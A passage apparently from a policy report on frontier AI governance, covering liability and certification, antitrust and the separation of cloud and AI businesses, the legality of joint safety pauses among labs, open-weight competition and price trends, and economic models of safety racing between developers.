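Other proposals, including Ball's plan and California's SB 813, would reduce liability in return for good behaviour. The Senate's RISE Act would give developers immunity for some errors if they publish technical information, including their models' limits, according to the text on congress.wiki. The bill mainly concerns tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for clients.

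A certificate gives a developer predictable costs and may attract companies that would avoid a voluntary audit. But the developer may stop improving once it qualifies. In the original example, if the certifier did not require the $0.5 billion of tests, the developer would have no financial reason to run them, however much money it had.

The Supreme Court has treated FDA approval differently for medical devices and drugs. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that the FDA's full approval of a device blocks many state lawsuits over the device's safety. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the FDA had approved. The AI LEAD Act is closer to *Wyeth*. A court could consider a developer's compliance with safety rules as evidence, but compliance would not defeat the claim. Breaking a safety rule would automatically make the product defective for the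 risk the rule was meant to reduce.

The case for a complete defence depends on how reliable the certificate is. A regulator that had tested a model thoroughly might know more than a jury. But AI testing is not that reliable, and under the FRONTIER Act the developer would choose its own verifier. A partial defence is therefore more suitable. It could, for example, rule out punitive damages but still require the developer to compensate victims.

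### Liability and innovation in medical devices

Developers and investors often warn that liability will drive useful products off the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, describes a case where it did. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

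Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others. The suppliers' polymer patents did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Most of the harm fell on patients and on the companies that lost their supply of materials.

By contrast, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), an earlier study by the same economists, suggests that liability can encourage innovation. It found that new medical-device patents fell in American states after they limited doctors' liability. Doctors who expect to pay for injuries have more reason to buy safer equipment, which can create a market for it. Hospitals and banks that were liable for AI mistakes might similarly pay more for reliable models. Patents are an imperfect measure in both studies, since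 they don't measure how safe a device is or how many patients it helps.

In 1998 Congress responded to the implant shortage with a law that protected most suppliers of raw materials but left implant manufacturers liable. An AI law could likewise protect a cloud company that only rents out chips. The case for protecting a frontier developer is weaker. DuPont had no say in how Vitek designed its implants, whereas a frontier developer can make its model safer in ways that a hospital or software firm cannot.

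## Antitrust and the separation of AI businesses

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, can change the structure of the AI industry by blocking a merger, cancelling an exclusive contract or splitting a company. Safety rules and lawsuits over harm leave that structure mostly unchanged. Competition law can also stop rivals from agreeing to slow AI development, even if they say the purpose is safety.

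### What competition law forbids

| Conduct | American law | What the enforcer must show | Possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or purchase of shares | Clayton Act, section 7 | The deal may substantially lessen competition | A chipmaker buys the main site for sharing models |
| Exclusive contract | Sherman Act, section 1 | It closes much of the market to rivals, and the harm outweighs the benefits | A developer may use only one cloud company |
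| Abuse of dominance | Sherman Act, section 2 | The company has monopoly power and excludes rivals by means other than a better product | A chipmaker delivers faster to customers who avoid its rivals |
| Agreement between rivals | Sherman Act, section 1 | The rivals agreed, and the agreement unreasonably restrains trade | Developers jointly delay their next models |

The European Union has similar rules in Articles 101 and 102 of its main treaty and in a separate merger regulation.

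Neither system forbids a company from growing large by making better products. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished unlawful monopolies from growth through a superior product, business skill or luck. If Anthropic became the only frontier developer because customers preferred Claude, a court could not break it up for that reason, but it could act if Anthropic had paid cloud companies to turn away its rivals.

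### One partnership, step by step

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and was its only cloud supplier until January 2025. Suppose a rival cloud company had sued over that exclusivity.

The court would have to define the market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes. One common method is to imagine a single company selling all rented AI computing power and ask whether it would profit from raising the price by 5 per cent. If each $100 sale costs the company $55 to supply, it earns $45. At $105 it earns $50, so the increase raises its profit only if it loses less than 10 per cent of its sales. If it would lose more than that because customers would build their own data centres, the market has to include those data centres too.

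Whether Microsoft counts as a monopolist depends on how the market is defined. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market, and European courts presume dominance at about 50 per cent. Microsoft would not count as a monopolist in a market that included all the world's AI computing power, since even Google, the largest owner, held only about a quarter of it.

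An exclusive contract can be challenged even if no monopolist is involved, but American courts usually require proof that the contract closed off at least 30 to 40 per cent of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic together used no more than about a fifth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a cloud company with exclusive contracts with both would still have been below that threshold. The claim would be stronger in a narrower market, such as leading models sold through cloud services. A business that wanted OpenAI's models from a major cloud company had to buy them from Microsoft, which could then sell it other products too.

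Microsoft could answer that its money paid for models that might not otherwise exist. If Microsoft lost, the court could end the exclusivity, restrict what OpenAI tells Microsoft about its plans, or make Microsoft sell its shares. The companies have already ended the exclusivity themselves, and OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud company since April 2026.

Shared ownership is now a greater concern. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it earns a lower return when they cut prices to win each other's customers. American law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, but it lets an investor hold minority stakes in both unless those stakes are likely to reduce competition substantially.

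### Inquiries into the partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand confidential documents to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue, some say in the developers' decisions and access to sensitive technical information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. Staff warned that these arrangements could leave other developers short of chips and make it harder for the partnered developers to switch cloud providers. Staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and no order is known to have followed.

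The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called competition among language models "pretty ferocious" and saw more risk among suppliers of chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments among the same few technology companies, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). But neither British nor European merger law fitted these partnerships well, and the authorities closed their reviews without examining the effects on competition in depth.

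| Partnership | Decision | Why the review ended |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Britain, September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | Britain, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Britain, March 2025 | Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control |
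| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Union, 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |

An investor can gain income, information and a loyal customer without triggering a merger review. Rules on conduct, however, apply whether or not one company controls another. For example, in December 2025 the European Commission opened a case over Meta's exclusion of rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order access for rivals while the case continued.

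### Google's search data and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 also covered AI. Google may not sign exclusive contracts for its Gemini app, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, and supply them with search results. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the ruling meant Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI (Slater, in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote*).

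Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The Justice Department had also asked him to make Google sell its shares in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. Both sides appealed in early 2026, and no ruling on the appeals was known by early December.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main platform on which developers share open-weight models. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia might, for example, make it harder to find models that run well on a rival's chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' chips and clouds, and it expects to complete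 the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from Groq, a start-up (Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*). If so, Nvidia may have used its strength in one market to win business in another. The department has not accused the company of breaking the law. Trump owns Nvidia shares, which would raise suspicion about any decision, although there is no sign that he has taken part in the investigation.

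Kirkwood wrote in late 2025 that antitrust efforts against Nvidia had largely stalled. In 2024, France's competition authority had warned of risks such as price fixing and discriminatory terms, but governments that want Nvidia's chips have a reason not to provoke the company.

### Parting infrastructure from AI systems

Jayapal's charter plan would require structural separation, so a company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, or AI systems, but not both. The plan would also ban exclusive bundles and shareholdings between the two kinds of company, Broadband Breakfast reports. Google would have to choose between its data centres and its Gemini models, and then sell its shares in Anthropic. Chartered AI companies also could not run search engines or social media, which would affect Google, Meta and xAI.

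A rule separating cloud companies from AI developers would resemble one Congress imposed in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A railway that owned a coal mine could delay a rival's coal. Likewise, a cloud company with its own model could give a competing developer older chips, charge it more or study its usage. The company would have no motive to do this if it didn't have a model.

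Mandatory access, which Jayapal's framework does not rely on, would let the owner keep the businesses together but require it to serve rivals on fair terms. This disrupts less than separation but needs constant supervision. When chips are scarce, officials would have to decide whether Google could serve Gemini before Claude, and at what price it should rent chips to both. Separation removes the motive to discriminate, so officials have less to police once the split is complete.

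Splitting an AI company can raise prices for customers. Suppose demand for an AI service is *Q = 100 − P*, where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* the number of customers, and the computing for each customer costs $20. An integrated monopolist earns most by charging $60. If it splits into a cloud company and a developer, each a monopolist, the cloud company charges the developer $60 and the developer charges customers $80, because each adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. But if several cloud companies compete and sell computing at cost, the developer again charges $60, and competition between developers would lower the price further. Separation therefore works best where both the cloud business and the developer have competitors.

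A split would also give up some engineering advantages. Google designs chips and models together, and a single security team can trace suspicious activity from a user's account to the machines that served it. Two companies would need contracts to do the same. Splitting one developer into two would duplicate safety work. If a test for biological weapons risks costs $100 million to develop, two developers working separately would spend $200 million. The extra money would improve detection, because two independent tests that each catch 60 per cent of flaws would together catch 84 per cent.

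Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", which leaves the hardest cases open. Anthropic could probably keep renting its computing power, but it is unclear whether OpenAI could own a data centre that served only its own models. In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved her earlier separation bill, which was aimed at large online platforms, but it never became law.

### What the 1956 Bell decree did for innovation

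The Bell System ran most of America's telephone network, made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest. The two sides settled in January 1956. Bell kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, without royalties, and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

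Martin Watzinger and three co-authors studied the results in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, and compared this with citations to other owners' patents from the same years and fields that had previously been cited as often. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

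The researchers found that all of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell still bought its equipment from Western Electric, so someone who used Bell's patents to design a better telephone exchange had almost nobody to sell it to. A later paper by Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patents rose by 19 per cent after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, and that most of the increase came from companies outside the old system.

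The Bell findings suggest that access to a leader's technology helps new AI companies only if they can also reach customers. Google's search data will be of little use to a new AI company if phone makers have promised every default position to Gemini, so Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts may matter as much as his order to share data.

The Bell evidence has limits. Citations measure how much later patents build on earlier ones, not whether the inventions were useful. Bell also had a steady income from regulated telephone charges and kept funding research after it lost its royalties, whereas an AI developer forced to share its work might invest less. Bell's patents were already public, but compulsory licensing of a frontier model could mean handing over its parameters, which would increase the risk of theft and misuse.

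### When rivals may cooperate on safety

American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically (*per se*), without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing models looks much like one.

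A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing, but he expects few company lawyers to rely on that.

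European law leaves more room for such an argument. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing-machine makers with over 90 per cent of European sales to stop making their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit as well as customers' lower electricity bills. AI developers could make a similar case for an agreement not to release models that fail a safety test, but they would have to show that no less restrictive agreement would work.

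| What rivals do | Legal risk in the United States | Legal risk in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans | Low, on the same condition |
| Develop common safety tests | Usually low, if each decides what to do with the results | Usually low, if the process is open and the standard voluntary |
| Do joint safety research | Rule of reason, with limited damages if they notify the government | Often exempt up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, with individual assessment above that |
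| Let a shared auditor trigger pauses | Uncertain | Uncertain, and probably dependent on Article 101(3) |
| Agree to limit training or delay releases | High, and possibly automatic illegality | High, unless the agreement meets all four conditions |
| Obey a law that limits training | Little | Little |

The shared auditor comes from a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses, and other developers pause work on similar models, until the danger is under control. Felstead considers separate contracts with an auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. But the notice, verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

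### Clearances and exemptions

Under American guidelines issued in 2000, the authorities would normally not challenge a collaboration between competitors if its members held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market (Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*). The authorities withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. A collaboration between the leading AI developers would probably have exceeded the 20 per cent limit anyway.

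Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He also pointed to a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats rarely breaks antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

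Neither a letter nor a guideline binds state attorneys general or private claimants, who can sue for three times their losses. If a joint slowdown reduced the value of 40 million subscriptions by $1 a month each, damages for a year would be $480 million, or $1.44 billion when tripled. A court could make any one of the companies pay the full amount.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for joint research that companies report to the government, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as only partial. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Felstead points out that obeying a statute is not a conspiracy, so a law requiring developers to pause would be simpler than relying on either act.

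### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei brought these questions into public debate on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable models. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. Holland & Knight explains that coordination could include joint limits on training computation or on using AI to improve AI.

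Amodei accepted that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for some of the discussions. OpenAI's Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support the same day. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). A colleague confirmed that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

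Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent business in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. The subscribers want damages and an order against joint limits on pace, computing power or release dates (Arab48, *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

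No ruling on the claims was known by early December. The subscribers' main difficulty is proving an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must allege more than that rivals behaved alike. The executives endorsed a slower pace, but none of their statements reported from the case set a limit or a date. The weeks of private talks could matter more if the companies discussed their development plans as well as their safety methods.

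Officials of both parties doubted that the companies needed special treatment. Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out. Two Biden-era enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, argued that existing law already allowed genuine safety work. In November, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a report from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber had asked opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One expert feared that if safety could justify less competition, other social goals soon would too.

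*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. American law protects joint lobbying, and developers that obeyed such limits would face little antitrust risk.

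### How a safety agreement could hide a cartel

A slowdown could raise developers' profits even if it did nothing for safety. If a joint limit let every developer cut its spending on computing power by a fifth without falling behind the others, OpenAI alone would save $10 billion a year at its 2026 rate. Customers would get weaker models than competition would have produced. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

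Carmakers have twice been accused of colluding to hold back pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American manufacturers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay such controls. The manufacturers settled without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies had met to discuss technical development, and much of that cooperation was lawful.

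In both cases the companies allegedly held back protective technology, while Amodei wants to hold back dangerous technology. That difference strengthens his case, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a delayed model was dangerous or just expensive to train. An agreement would be easier to trust if a government-appointed tester decided when a pause began and ended, and if the pause covered only models with the dangerous ability. The companies would also have to avoid discussing prices, customers and release plans with each other, and newcomers would need to be able to meet the same safety standard without the incumbents' consent.

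## Open competition, open-weight models and racing

A government can also write few or no special rules for frontier AI. Developers would still have to obey ordinary laws on fraud, defective products and monopolies. But nobody would need permission to train a model, and anyone who could raise the money could enter the market. Rivals and customers would handle much of what other policies leave to officials.

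### The case for leaving the market open

When customers can leave, a developer that charges too much or sells an unreliable model loses business without any official having to prove wrongdoing. Rivals also have a reason to look for each other's faults, as Amazon's engineers did when they found a way around one of Anthropic's safeguards. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission.

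Competition also limits the damage from a mistake. If one company adopts a bad safety method, others can keep a better one, whereas a bad national rule binds every company until the government changes it. Special rules also cost small companies more in proportion to their revenue, so they may protect the leading companies they were meant to restrain. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations over government control of particular AI companies.

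The most important argument for open competition may be political, because an official who wanted every chatbot to avoid a subject would have to pressure many developers, some of them abroad. A market with several suppliers also let the Pentagon replace Claude and let Anthropic survive losing the Pentagon's business. Open-weight models add to this protection because neither a company nor a government can switch off the copies people already have.

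Advocates of open-weight models expect them to lower prices too. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a model whose weights, or parameters, are public. Competition between hosts selling the same model then pushes its price towards the cost of computing.

### How far prices have fallen

AI companies charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text. A million tokens equal about 750,000 English words, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

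In June 2026 OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens. Five weeks later it cut the price to 20 cents. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic priced its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 in November, down from $10 for the previous version. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price eight days later.

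Estimates of the longer trend vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the median price, unadjusted for quality, fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than 50 cents three years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cheapest models at each level of performance on a test, and finds that the price of a given level fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

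The decline looks much slower across the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared thousands of advertised prices with models' test scores and estimated that the price for a given quality fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Almost all of that fall came from better new models, since developers seldom cut the price of old ones. Zhu found no fall between January and July 2026, although the data end before most of the recent cuts. There were also too few data to show whether the price of completing a task had fallen, which is what customers care about, and recent models tend to use more tokens per task.

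Competition only partly explains the lower prices. Better chips and software would reduce a monopolist's costs too, though a monopolist would pass on less of the saving. Investors may also be paying for some of the discount, since OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Prices could rise again if investors stopped covering such losses.

### How close the rivals are

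The best model changes often. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, Google took the top score from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in December, Google took it again in February 2026 and OpenAI regained it in March. The margins were small, less than one point in December, while the uncertainty in each score was several points. Customers could therefore choose between close substitutes, but from only a few companies.

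Open-weight models trail the most capable models by some months. Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI have each measured the delay, but their methods differ, so the figures do not form a single trend.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models up to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
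| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

*How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more dependable than open ones with similar scores, especially when a user keeps giving them new kinds of work.

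Many developers accept that disadvantage for a lower price. Dong-A Ilbo reports that in one week of October, Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, so the share overstates Chinese companies' position in the whole market. New suppliers are still arriving. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes American open-weight models released in October, including a set from Reflection, a newer company with more than 40 partners.

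Competition makes open-weight models cheap, but it could also leave nobody willing to train them. If hosts charge only the cost of computing, they contribute nothing to the developer's training costs, which must then be covered by its own service, a wealthy parent company or a government. Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's strength to state subsidies, while Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money before others do. Easy entry therefore does not guarantee that followers will keep up.

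### What competing teams choose

Critics of open competition worry more about racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

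A success is worth 1 to the winner and *1 − e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability matters more in the race than cutting precautions does.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by *1/μ* for each unit it gives up, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which has a probability of *1/n*. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, *se/μ = 1/n*, so that:

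*s = μ ÷ (en)*

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take the most risk, because strong ones can win without taking as much. If every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A team with a narrow lead must cut its precautions until overtaking it would require more risk than the second team finds worthwhile.

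The next table applies the formulas to teams with the greatest enmity (*e = 1*) and *μ = 2*.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0 per cent | 33.3 per cent | 41.7 per cent |
| Five teams | 60 per cent | 66.7 per cent | 67.2 per cent |

The most able team wins in every case, as it would if all the teams were fully careful, so the teams take risks without improving their positions.

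Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With *e = 0.5* and *μ = 6*, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. This case does not fit frontier AI well, because developers can roughly judge their rivals' ability from public tests.

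The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's ability, so it is not a general argument against disclosure. Audits that let rivals confirm each other's precautions could support an agreement to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. They recommend merging teams and reducing enmity, for example by sharing technology. Owning shares in a rival might reduce enmity too, although competition authorities distrust such holdings.

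### A race between two firms

A smaller example with invented numbers shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one hurries, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent and the chance of disaster to 10 per cent, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, and the careful firm 18. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is 18 per cent, so each can expect 41.

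| | Firm B is careful | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A 49, B 49 | A 18, B 72 |
| Firm A hurries | A 72, B 18 | A 41, B 41 |

A earns more by hurrying whether B is careful (72 instead of 49) or hurries too (41 instead of 18). The same is true of B, so both hurry and earn 41, although each would have earned 49 if both had been careful. Outsiders lose even more, because their expected loss would rise from 20 to 180 if a disaster cost them 1,000. Neither firm takes that loss into account.

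A payment after a disaster could change the choice. If each firm has to pay *F* after any disaster, whoever caused it, being careful against a careful rival is better when:

*49 − 0.02F > 72 − 0.1F*

This requires *F* to exceed 287.5, whether or not the rival hurries. That is nearly three times the prize, so a firm whose only large asset is the prize could not pay it.

The incentive to hurry also depends on how much speed helps and how much more the winner gets than the loser. If hurrying raised a firm's chance of winning to less than about 54 per cent, rather than 80, each firm would do better by being careful, even without a fine. The same would be true if the chance stayed at 80 per cent but the winner took only 57 of the 100 and the loser 43. Frontier AI is somewhat like this second case today, since the leader changes every few months and the runners-up keep their customers. A model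 that greatly sped up the development of its successors would make finishing first worth much more.

Repeated races can also help. Suppose the two firms compete again with every generation of models, and each threatens to hurry in all later rounds if the other ever hurries. A firm that hurries first gets 72 in that round and 41 in every later one, compared with 49 in every round if both stay careful. Care is the better choice if a firm values each next round at least 74 per cent as much as the current one. But each firm must be able to see whether the other was careful, and the threat has no force in a race that both expect to be the last.

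Recent model releases are consistent with the racing argument. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their leading models within hours of each other. In November, TecAdmin counted new top models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days. This timing does not prove that anyone cut precautions, because companies that had tested their models thoroughly could have kept to the same timetable.

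### Airlines, banks and patents

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines over the years 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits later had more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the group. This fits the fear that a price war leaves less money for maintenance and training.

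However, accident rates kept falling after Congress began letting airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, while federal safety rules stayed in force. Price competition can evidently coexist with improving safety if the rules forbid airlines to save money by skipping inspections. Airlines also have stronger private reasons to be careful than AI developers do, because a crash kills their own customers and destroys their own aircraft.

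Bank owners who can count on future profits have more to lose if their bank fails. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that growing competition had reduced the value of American banks' protected positions, which encouraged them to take more risk. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

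Better evidence of cause and effect comes from the nineteenth century. American law then required a new national bank to have twice as much capital in a town of more than 6,000 people as in a smaller one. When a census put a town just above the limit, new banks found it harder to enter, while existing banks could carry on as before. Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck used this rule in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022) and found that where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to fail.

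Other economists dispute that competition always makes banks riskier. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló showed in a 2005 paper that banks with little competition may charge higher interest, which can push their borrowers into riskier projects. That objection applies less to AI, where customers do not have to take greater risks to pay a higher subscription. The point about future profits applies more directly, because a developer that expects to earn money for years has more to lose from a disaster than one that needs its next release to impress investors.

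Competition's effect on innovation is also mixed. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors compared the patents of British companies in different industries from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest when competition was moderate. When companies are evenly matched, each tries to get ahead of its rivals with a better product. When one is far behind, strong competition reduces the profit it could make by catching up, so it may stop trying. Aamir Hashmi's later study of American companies found a slightly negative relationship instead, so the British pattern may not hold everywhere.

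OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are close enough for competition to speed up their work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that closeness is also dangerous, because a developer with a narrow lead has little room for precautions. Requiring every leading developer to run the same safety tests would slow them all by a similar amount and leave their reasons to innovate mostly intact. In the two-firm game, a rule that effectively banned hurrying would raise each firm's expected payoff from 41 to 49. Supporters of open competition could therefore accept a testing requirement and still keep entry easy, provided newcomers could meet it at a reasonable cost.

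### Why nobody can recall published weights

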